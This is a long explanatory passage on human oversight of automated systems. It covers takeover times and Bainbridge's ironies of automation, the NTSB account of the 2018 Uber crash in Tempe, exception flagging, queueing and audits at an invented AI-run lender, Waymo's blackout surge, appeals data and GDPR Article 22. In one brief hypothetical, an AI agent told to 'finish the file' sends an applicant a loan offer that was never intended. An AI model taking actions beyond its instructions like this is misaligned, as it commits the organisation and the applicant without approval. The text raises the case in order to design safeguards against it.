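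Martens and Zhang (2020) note in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that takeover times have a long tail and that collisions happen at the slow end of it. A system designed for the average driver will therefore not give slower drivers enough time. They also point out that the meta-analysis measured how quickly people took over, but not how well.

Nearly all of these studies used driving simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average time of only 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars. Simulator times may therefore be too long for some real situations, but the drivers and emergencies in the two settings could differ in many other ways.

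### Bainbridge's argument and the out-of-the-loop problem

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) gives the classic explanation of why takeovers go wrong, drawing mainly on industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch the automatic controls and step in when they fail. People do this job badly, and automation takes away the daily work that would have prepared them for it.

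Bainbridge argued from earlier experiments on vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm has to detect problems instead, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic controls can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control.

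An operator who steps in may not know what state the plant is in. Bainbridge observed that people who ran plants by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone answering an alarm doesn't have that time and has to act on very little information.

The person taking over may also lack the necessary skill, because skills fade without use. An experienced operator brings the process smoothly to a new level with a few small adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. Someone who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether the process is malfunctioning or their own adjustments are making it worse. Yet a takeover usually happens because something unusual has gone wrong, so it requires more skill than ordinary work.

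People who stop taking part in a task lose track of its current state and, over time, lose the ability to do it. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, and experiments that compare different amounts of automation tend to support it. People generally do better with more automation while it works, but worse when it fails and they have to continue by hand. The losses appear to be largest when the machine chooses the action as well as analysing the information. Not every experiment finds these losses, though, and most of the participants were students doing simulated tasks.

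This gives the lender a reason to care which functions it automates. Reviewers get practice at making lending decisions when they receive the AI's analysis of a bank statement and still choose whether to lend, but not when they only supervise automatic decisions.

The evidence on attention in cars is less clear. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed, although some studies found that drivers glanced away from the road much more often while the automation was on.

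The evidence for long-term skill loss is also incomplete. The studies Bainbridge cites on manual skill compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones. They didn't follow the same people before and after automation, so they don't show how fast skills fade. She also worried that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would never learn the same skills. The lender would face this problem as soon as it hired reviewers who had never decided an application without the AI. It can't assume they would match its current staff's 8 percent error rate.

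### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the final seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

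| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | – | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
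| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, holds back braking for one second and gives no alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Steers left |
| 0 | The car hits her at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The machine's first failure was that it detected the woman more than five seconds before the crash but didn't recognise the emergency until 1.2 seconds before. The software didn't allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It also discarded an object's past movements whenever it reclassified the object, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road.

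The software then did nothing for one of those 1.2 seconds. Uber had built in the pause because the software might detect a hazard that wasn't there and brake violently. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if it could prevent the collision within its braking limit. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

Uber relied on the operator to act during that second, but the software did not alert her that it had stopped acting. Even an alert at the start of the pause would have left her less than half the average takeover time researchers have measured.

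The operator had been looking down for five seconds. She began to steer about a second after she looked up, so she lost most of the time while looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

During the trip, the operator spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down toward where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully, especially if it seldom fails. Familiarity may help explain her distraction, since she had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. The half-hour limit on vigilance does not explain it well, because the streaming started before the car reached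 the public road.

The company had weakened the other protections. In the autumn of 2017, it reduced the crew from two people to one, which let it run more test cars. It also switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking whenever its own software was driving. The two sets of radar could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands.

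Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on phone use, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017 based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which directly measured whether she was watching the road.

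Uber's operator training covered people crossing away from crosswalks, a hazard the software had not been designed to anticipate. The company knew of the danger and relied on the operator to handle it. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It also cited the pedestrian's impaired state and her decision to cross where she did, as well as Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

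### When a person hands the task to the machine

Nineteen minutes before the crash, the same operator had taken over from the software without trouble. It sounded an alert that it was disengaging, she took control three seconds later, and she switched it back on ten seconds after that.

To hand over to the software, an operator had to both pull up a knob and press a button, and this worked only on a mapped route. These checks made it hard to start the software by accident or in the wrong place, but operators still had to avoid using it in heavy rain or snow.

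An office can build in the same kind of check. Suppose an analyst at the lender tells an AI agent to "finish the file" on a business loan, meaning to complete the paperwork. The agent also has permission to send letters, so it sends the applicant an offer. The lender could have prevented this by making the agent restate the task for the analyst's approval before starting, including what would count as finished and which actions it would take outside the company. Removing the agent's permission to send offers would be safer still, because the analyst might approve the restatement without reading it.

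People can also be wrong about who has control. Suppose a reviewer opens an application to check one detail, and the software marks the application as under human review. The reviewer then closes it, assuming the AI will decide it. But the AI skips every application with that mark, so neither of them decides it and the applicant is left waiting.

To prevent this, the person or machine handling a case should keep it until the other accepts it. The screen should show who has the case, and the software should warn someone if the person holding it hasn't touched it for a day. Under the same rule, the car in Tempe would have kept braking as hard as it could until the operator took control. A machine that is about to hand over may be working badly, but stopping it before anyone has taken over can be worse.

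### Earlier warnings

An earlier warning would help, but the machine can give one only if it detects the problem in time. Uber's software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path. It could have sounded an alert then, but if it had done so for every such object, the operator would have heard alerts throughout the trip and she would probably have learned to ignore them.

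Liang and colleagues propose timing the warning to suit the driver. The car would predict how long the driver needs to take over in that situation and add a margin. They expect results to improve as the margin grows, then worsen if it gets too long, because a driver who sees no danger may treat the alert as a false alarm. They don't give a figure for the best margin, and they describe the approach as promising but in need of further study.

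Predicting how long a person needs to take over is useful when the machine's limits are known in advance, such as the end of a mapped route. It helps much less in a sudden emergency. In Tempe, the software identified the danger with only 1.2 seconds left, so even a perfect prediction that the operator needed three seconds would have been useless.

The lender can use early warnings more easily because a few false alarms a month take little of its attention. If its credit bureau announces a new data format, the lender can postpone other work and tell reviewers a week ahead that they may have to take over. It can also explain the warning, so they don't have to start by finding out what has happened.

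### Stopping without a person

The car in Tempe had a factory-fitted system that might have prevented the collision. Volvo simulated how that system would have responded, using 20 variations of the woman's movements. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking by itself at 1.4 seconds. Without any response from the driver, the car avoided the woman in 17 of the 20 simulations and slowed to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three.

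The warning alone would have come slightly too late for a driver with an average takeover time, but the automatic braking could act more than a second after the warning and still prevent most of the collisions. Volvo ran the simulations on its own system and assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real results might have been worse. In an independent test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the standard car also either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

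After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's system switched on, removed the one-second pause and let its own software brake hard even when braking could only soften an impact. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph. That result does not show how the new settings would perform at higher speeds.

Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response whatever it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built. Aircraft are harder to shut down because they can't stop in mid-air, and people or machines have to keep them stable.

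For the lender, stopping means letting applications wait until the AI works again. We assumed earlier that each day of waiting costs it 10 per application in lost customers. Suppose that reviewers who have lost practice get 12 percent of applications wrong, another invented figure, while the repaired AI gets 6 percent wrong. At 500 per mistake, using these reviewers costs an extra 30 per application on average, so waiting is cheaper if the repair takes less than three days. Reviewers who have stayed in practice and get 8 percent wrong cost only an extra 10, so using them is cheaper if the repair takes more than a day.

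These sums leave out the applicants' own losses. Someone who needs money to repair a van may lose a week's work while the lender waits, even if waiting saves the lender money. A stop that is safe for the organisation can still harm the people who depend on it, just as a car that stops by itself in a fast lane endangers the drivers behind.

### Practice without the machine

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift or, if that was impractical, giving them time on a simulator. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the controls to manual. She took this as a sign of how much people value their skill and the confidence that they could take over if they had to.

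The lender could have its reviewers decide 500 applications a month without the AI. If they get 8 percent wrong instead of the AI's 6 percent, using live applications would lead to 10 more mistakes a month, costing 5,000 in total. Using old loans with known outcomes would avoid that cost and show reviewers whether they were right. That matters if, as Bainbridge argued, this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback.

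Practicing on 500 old loans a month, at three minutes each, would take reviewers 25 hours a month and cost 12,000 a year in wages. If the practice kept their error rate at 8 percent instead of 12, it would prevent about 13 mistakes and save roughly 6,700 on each day they had to take over. It would pay for itself if they took over on about two days a year. The lender doesn't know in advance how fast its reviewers would lose their skills, but it could tell from their results on the old loans.

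Besides reading old loans, staff need to practise the takeover itself, including finding out who can suspend the AI, where the waiting applications are and which data they can trust. They could do this in a planned drill on a quiet morning. The driving studies give some reason to expect a drill to help, since people took over faster after an earlier takeover in the same experiment. The lender should tell staff that it is a drill. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often just to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it.

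Practice also has limits, because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore wanted training to teach general strategies instead of specific responses. She concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because people who work with them get so few chances to learn on the job. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends her argument to training, procedures and design, each of which can add to the problem it is meant to solve. For example, a drill that always uses the same fault could teach reviewers to look for that fault and miss others.

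### A written summary for a long task

When an AI agent stops after six hours of work on a business loan, the analyst who takes over is like Bainbridge's operator arriving at an unfamiliar process. The agent may have read 200 documents and sent the applicant several requests. Plant operators used to spend 15 to 30 minutes getting a feel for the process before taking over, and a written summary could replace some of that time for the analyst.

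The summary should start with why the agent stopped and how long the analyst has to act. It should then set out the original task, what the agent has done, which of those actions can't be undone, and what is still in progress. If the agent has already asked the applicant's accountant for new figures, the analyst needs to know that to avoid repeating the request. The summary should also list what the agent did not check and link each important claim to the original document.

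But a fluent summary can give the analyst false confidence. If the agent misread the company's debts in the first hour, the summary will probably repeat the mistake, and automation bias makes the analyst less likely to look for it. The software should therefore produce the list of actions from its own logs instead of having the agent generate it. The logs can record which letters went out and when, even if the agent omits a letter from its summary.

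The lender can test its summaries before relying on them. It could give an analyst a half-finished loan with one planted error in the agent's work, and measure how long the analyst takes to correctly explain the state of the case and choose the next step. This is the office equivalent of takeover time. If it is 40 minutes, the agent has to stop at least 40 minutes before any deadline the analyst must meet.

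## How exceptions are flagged, queued and resolved

An AI that is working normally will still receive cases it should not decide. When the hypothetical lender's AI decides by default, the reviewers can handle the exceptions only if the right cases reach them and they have time to examine those cases.

### How a case becomes an exception

The simplest trigger is a fixed rule. The lender's software sends every application for more than 20,000 to a person, because the AI isn't authorized to decide on larger amounts. A manager can easily check that such a rule works, but it covers only situations that someone anticipated.

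Low machine confidence is a broader trigger for flagging a case. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) examines software that classifies a text's attitude towards a person or organisation. On one collection of texts, the software got 13 percent of all its answers wrong, and 42 percent of the tenth it was least confident about. That tenth contained only about a third of all the errors, so flagging it alone would miss most of them. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports a similar limit for AI agents. The least-confident fifth of their runs contained only half of all errors.

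Equally accurate systems can differ in how well their confidence identifies their mistakes. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. GPT-5.4 got 72.8 percent of the audits right and Sonnet 5 got 72.5 percent. But for the systems to meet a 76 percent reliability target, people had to review 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's audits and only 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's. An organization that chose between two models on accuracy alone could end up with about a third more review work.

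Unfamiliar input, such as the applications from drivers paid through a new app, needs its own trigger that doesn't depend on the AI's confidence.

The lender could also run a second model and flag every application on which the two disagree. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tests a version of this that measures how low a probability the second model assigns to the first model's answer. On a general knowledge test, this measure predicted errors better than the first model's own uncertainty in 12 of 15 model pairs.

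But disagreement cannot reveal a mistake that both models make, and language models share many. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more errors in common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time, and that a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model.

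A loan decision has only two possible answers, so when two models are both wrong about an application, they agree. Suppose the lender's second model also makes 600 mistakes, half of them on the same applications as the first. The two would disagree on 600 applications, and reviewers who checked those could find 300 of the first model's errors. The other 300 would look safer than before, because both models had reached the same answer.

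The remaining triggers depend on people. A clerk who hears three callers describe the same odd refusal may notice a fault that no score shows, but will report it only if reporting is quick and somebody replies. Applicants know things about themselves that are missing from the file, but their complaints usually arrive after the decision has harmed them.

### From escalation to correction

Suppose the lender's AI rejects a teacher's application because a credit bureau has merged her record with that of someone with the same name who defaulted. No automatic trigger flags the file, because it looks ordinary and the AI's confidence is high, but the teacher complains.

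Escalating the teacher's case means sending it to someone with the authority to settle it, not to a clerk who can only repeat the refusal. The case also needs a named owner, a deadline and a rule for what happens in the meantime. The refusal stands while she waits, so any delay harms her. If the lender had instead flagged a payment before releasing it, the delay would also protect the lender's money.

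The reviewer who takes the case opens the bureau's record, sees two dates of birth and approves the loan. The lender remedies the error by writing to the teacher with an offer and asking the bureau to separate the records. To correct the process, the lender also has to look for other applicants with two dates of birth on one record, reopen their cases and add a fixed rule that flags any new record like this. Otherwise every other applicant with a merged record has to complain too. A manager should be responsible for correcting the process, since the reviewer's task ends when the teacher gets her answer.

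It helps if reviewers record errors by category so that they can be counted. Auditors in SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, note both which part of a case was wrong and the cause (Chohlas-Wood, 2026, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*). An entry might pair "wages and salaries" with a data-entry mistake. Twenty such entries in a month point to a fault in a form or in software that nobody would see by looking at cases one at a time.

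The people involved depend on the model:

| | Human-led | Balanced | Machine-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raises the exception | The reviewer on the case, or the applicant | A reviewer who meets a case the sharing rule did not foresee, an automatic check, or the applicant | Automatic flags, monitoring staff, or the applicant |
| Who settles it | A senior reviewer | A senior reviewer | A reviewer assigned to exceptions |
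| Who corrects the process | The credit manager | The owner of the sharing rule | The owner of the mandate |

In the balanced model, reviewers handle the cases that the deferral rule passes to them as ordinary work, and an exception is a case that the rule sends to the wrong side or doesn't cover. In the human-led model, somebody opens every file and can raise an exception, although three minutes may not be enough to notice a second date of birth. In the machine-led model, nobody sees a case unless a trigger flags it or an applicant raises it.

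### How many flags are real

The figures in this example are invented. In the machine-led version, the automatic flags together catch 180 of the AI's 600 errors (30 percent) and also flag 188 of its 9,400 correct decisions (2 percent). Reviewers therefore get 368 flags a month, of which 49 percent are real errors, and the other 420 errors pass without a flag.

Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *s* the share of errors that the flags catch and *f* the share of correct decisions that they flag by mistake. The share of flags that are real is

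*es* / (*es* + (1 − *e*)*f*)

If the lender then installs a better AI that gets only 1 percent of applications wrong, and the flagging works as before, most flags will be false alarms.

| Per month (invented figures) | AI wrong on 6% | AI wrong on 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 600 | 100 |
| Errors flagged | 180 | 30 |
| Correct decisions flagged | 188 | 198 |
| Total flags | 368 | 228 |
| Share of flags that are real | 49% | 13% |
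| Errors that pass unflagged | 420 | 70 |

There are fewer errors to find and slightly more correct decisions to flag by mistake, even though the flags are no less sensitive. The same thing happens in hospitals. *ESR Essentials*, a guide to performance measures for radiologists, describes an approved program that looks for unsuspected blood clots in the lungs. It detects 94 percent of clots and correctly clears 95 percent of patients without one. At a hospital where 3 percent of patients have a clot, 63 percent of its alarms are false.

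Overall accuracy hides this because most decisions are correct. For rare laboratory errors, such as blood from one patient in a tube labelled for another, *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* recommends reporting the share of alerts that identify real errors, the number of alerts per specimen tested and the manual work the alerts create. The lender should track the same three figures and recalculate them whenever it changes the AI.

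Checking flags can be worthwhile even when few of them point to real errors. If each check takes a reviewer 30 minutes and costs the lender 20, and each error prevented saves 500, checking saves money as long as more than 4 percent of flags are real. A share of 13 percent is well above that threshold. This assumes that reviewers recognise every real error and leave correct decisions unchanged.

### Attention when most flags are false

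That assumption becomes less safe as real errors get rarer. A reviewer who has dismissed ten false alarms in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be false too. If reviewers at the improved lender dismissed half of the 30 real errors and wrongly overturned 8 percent of the 198 correct decisions, they would prevent 15 errors and cause 16.

*Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) cites studies in which clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug-safety alerts. Some overrides may have been mistakes, so these figures do not directly measure false alarms. False alerts also take up time that alert counts do not measure. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, radiologists who read scans remotely described second-guessing themselves and doing extra communication work because of false warnings of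 bleeding in the brain.

The lender could rank its flags by strength, so that reviewers see the strong ones first and spend less time on the weak ones. In the patient-monitoring study, about 25 percent of the weaker alerts were real, compared with 66 percent of the stronger ones. The lender could also raise the threshold for flagging, but more errors would then go unflagged.

Experiments on visual search give some idea of how rarity affects people who are trying to do well. Radiologists and airport screeners, among others, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to find a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10 percent of the displays, close to the 13 percent of flags that were real at the improved lender. The students found more of the Ts in these ordinary displays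 when the researchers mixed in extra displays that contained a T, or added a block in which half the displays did, and told them afterwards whether a T had been there. False alarms stayed at about 2 percent or less.

This suggests that the planted errors the lender might use to measure its human-led reviewers can also improve their performance. Becker and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to people thinking targets were more common, and less to the feedback. But planting one letter did little to help people find a different one. If the lender planted only forged payslips, its reviewers would probably get no better at spotting merged credit records. Judging a loan is also less clear-cut than finding a letter, so false alarms might not stay as low.

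### How the queue grows

The lender assigns 200 of its 520 reviewer hours a month to exceptions and uses the rest for monitoring, audits and practice. At 30 minutes each, the 368 flags in an ordinary month take 184 hours, or 92 percent of the assigned time.

This leaves less slack than it seems, because flags arrive at uneven intervals. In the simplest textbook queueing model, flags arrive at random and one person working 200 hours stands in for all the reviewers. The average wait before anyone opens a case is the handling time multiplied by *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of assigned hours in use. At 92 percent, the wait is almost six working hours. With 250 assigned hours, *u* would fall to about 74 percent and the wait to less than an hour and a half.

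If the number of flags rises by 30 percent, to about 478 a month, reviewing them all takes 239 hours. The reviewers' 200 hours cover only 400 cases, so the backlog grows by about 78 cases a month and reaches about 235 after three months. If the number of flags then returns to normal, the reviewers can handle only 32 extra cases a month and need more than seven months to clear the backlog.

The lender could prevent this by moving 39 hours from other work as soon as the surge starts. It needs someone with the authority to do that, and an alarm based on the age of the oldest case, because a monthly average can stay low while a few people wait for weeks. Reviewers might instead keep up by spending 25 minutes on each case rather than 30, which may do little harm. If the number of flags tripled, they would have only 11 minutes per case. Managers may also be tempted to make the flags less sensitive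 until the queue disappears, but the same errors would then go unseen.

The order of review also matters, because taking the oldest case first can leave an urgent one waiting behind a harmless one, even if it seems fair. For food benefits, Chohlas-Wood simulated a process in which an AI would flag specific discrepancies in a file and a statistical model would estimate how likely each case was to contain an error. Reviewers would check the flagged cases first and then the unflagged ones, starting each group with the cases most likely to contain an error.

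Under the main assumptions, using the risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as this combination. The gap depends partly on generous assumptions about an AI tool that the study did not build or test. The study assumed, for example, that 80 percent of the tool's flags would be real and that reviewers could check a flag in 5 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for each part of a case without one. The result held over a wide range of other values, but only 49 percent of the lender's flags are real, and each takes half an hour to check.

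### When exceptions share a cause

The queue calculation above assumes that flags occur independently. If they did, the monthly total would rarely differ from 368 by more than about 40, and a rise of 110 would almost never happen. Large surges therefore usually mean that many cases have the same cause.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, faced such a surge in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the power cut caused "a concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation. Replies slowed, and some waiting cars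 added to the congestion.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that some signals failed as early as noon, but its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, the requests rose far above their usual level, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and after more than 96 percent of all the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to move more than 60 cars by hand, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026).

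CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts the fleet at more than 2,500 vehicles, so each worker covers roughly 36. That ratio can be enough when cars request help at different times. In a power cut, many cars reach dark traffic signals within the same hour, and each car that waits at a junction can hold up others.

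CBS News adds that the mobile network failed and cars lost contact with the company, while Waymo, in its filing, attributes the slow replies to the number of requests. These explanations could both be true, because the same power cut could have increased the need for help and cut the cars off from the people who provide it. City officials also had trouble reaching the company, and got through only after the mayor called.

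Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told reporters that the government should require backup remote staff for such failures. Waymo chose mainly to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so cars there need to ask less often, and an internal alert warns staff when requests about dead traffic signals surge. The company had introduced the confirmation checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

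The new approach lets a person answer a question once for the whole fleet instead of hundreds of times. It also removes a human check under unusual conditions, so safety depends on how well the cars handle dark junctions on their own. Because it addresses only blackouts, it would not have prevented the gridlock of 4 July 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars in the city's Presidio, where some ran out of power and needed towing.

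When cases share a cause, resolving one can also depend on resolving another first. According to a commentary published by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, some robotaxis were blocking others during the power cut, so workers may have had to free particular cars first. This is difficult if the remote service treats every car as a separate problem.

The lender faces a milder version of this problem, because loans can usually wait, while a car stopped at a junction is already causing harm. If the lender's credit bureau stops supplying one field and 1,500 applications trigger a flag, reviewers would need 750 hours to open them all, almost four months of the time assigned to exceptions. A manager should hold the whole batch, have the field restored and run the applications again. The software can help by grouping flags by cause and warning someone when one group suddenly grows.

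### Checking the cases nobody flagged

Even good triggers miss many errors. The system in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) sent 27.7 percent of its outputs to review, which reduced the number of wrong outputs it accepted by 60.4 percent but still left about 564. In the screening process in *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, no eye doctor looks at an image that the AI has cleared, so nobody can catch a missed disease later. Making the AI more cautious recovered some of the missed cases of diabetic eye disease with little extra review, but for age-related macular degeneration it recovered few and added much more work.

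To learn how many errors the flags miss, the lender has to check a random sample of the unflagged cases. Of the 9,632 unflagged cases each month, 420 (4.4 percent) are wrong, so a sample of 300 should contain about 13 errors. Because samples vary by chance, if auditors found 13, the true error rate could plausibly be between about 2 and 7 percent. A sample of 300 is therefore large enough to show that the flags miss many errors, but not to detect a small improvement from one month to the next.

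Suppose the auditors found no errors in the 300 cases. If the true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of that result would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. The lender could then say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent. It could not say that there were no errors, since a rate of 1 percent would still mean 96 wrong decisions a month. At this lender's true rate of 4.4 percent, a sample with no errors would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 samples, so it would be more likely that the auditors had not looked properly.

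The calculation works only if the auditors can recognise an error. If they only reread the file the AI read, they will miss whatever the file leaves out. For SNAP audits, US states draw a random sample each month of households that receive food benefits. Auditors re-examine the files, but also interview the people again and collect new information. Chohlas-Wood assumes that an AI could catch wages that a caseworker copied wrongly from a payslip, but not income from a job the applicant never mentioned, because the documents usually contain no trace of it.

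At 30 minutes per case, auditing the lender's sample of 300 takes 150 hours, and phone calls to employers would add to that. The lender could draw the sample once a quarter, or take 100 cases a month and combine the results. It shouldn't replace random cases with suspicious ones to find more errors per hour. Picking suspicious cases is sensible for review, but the lender could no longer use the sample to estimate the error rate among the rest.

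### How much appeals catch

An organisation might expect people whose requests it refuses to find the mistakes that its flags miss. Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US government's traditional health insurance for older people, provides data on a very large scale. Its insurers often require prior authorisation, which means they must approve a treatment before they pay for it.

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part, 7.7 percent of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of those denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the decisions appealed. Appeals therefore changed roughly 380,000 decisions, about 9 percent of all denials, while about 3.6 million denials were never appealed.

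The 80 percent success rate on appeal can't be applied to uncontested denials, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. KFF also notes that a denial may be reversed because the first request lacked a required document. Success rates range from 51.0 percent at Kaiser to 95.5 percent at Centene, and in traditional Medicare only 28.7 percent of appeals succeeded in 2022. The figures include decisions by both people and software, and insurers do not report how many denials were automated, so the data can't show whether appeals succeed more or less often when the denial was automated.

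Few people appeal, even when health care is at stake and most appeals succeed. The share of denials appealed ranged from 1.6 percent at Kaiser to 19.9 percent at CVS Health. A low number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that an organisation's decisions are right. A legal right to contest a decision mainly helps people who know about it and have the time and energy to use it.

Suppose half of the lender's 420 unflagged errors are wrong refusals. If those 210 applicants appealed and won at the same rates as Medicare Advantage patients, 24 would appeal and about 19 would win. The other 210 errors are loans to people who won't repay, and none of those borrowers will appeal an approval. Appeals would therefore correct fewer than 5 percent of the unflagged errors.

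Appeals can still be useful beyond those 19 cases. The teacher's complaint led the lender to other applicants with merged records, who had never appealed. The lender can make appeals easier by explaining how to appeal in the refusal letter and accepting a phone call instead of a form. But more appeals mean more cases for the same reviewers, at perhaps 30 minutes each, so the lender has to include them when it decides how many hours to assign to exceptions.

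## What the law asks of human oversight and who answers for errors

The lender can choose how many hours to spend on appeals, but in some countries the law requires it to offer them. This requirement usually depends on whether a machine or a person made the decision, which gives organisations a reason to put a person in the process even if that person doesn't affect the outcome.

### When a decision counts as automated

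Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts some automated decisions about people. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three conditions for the rule to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's introduction gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

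An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

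A machine-led lender therefore needs one of these grounds for every application, and a balanced lender needs one for the 8,000 that its AI decides alone. The balanced lender also has to keep reviewers free for applicants who ask for a human review. Its reviewers have time for only about 80 extra reviews a month, so they can't handle all the requests if more than 1 percent of those 8,000 applicants ask.

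A human-led lender is outside Article 22 only if its reviewers do more than sign off on the machine's recommendations. The EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines in 2017 that require human involvement to be meaningful and not a token review. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reports that, under some official guidance, decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with the machine too often.

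How often reviewers agree with the machine is a poor test, though, because people who override at random also disagree with it. The lender's review records would be better evidence, as would how well its reviewers catch planted errors.

### The SCHUFA ruling

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union extended Article 22 to some scores that a person looks at before deciding. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but the bureau would not give the details. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

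The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the bureau could say that it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen. In the dispute before the court, a low score almost always led the bank to refuse the application.

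If the invented lender bought its risk scores from another company, that company would probably be making automated decisions, even if a reviewer signed every one. The ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it applies less clearly to a lender that calculates its own. It is also unclear how much reliance, short of "almost all cases", counts as strong.

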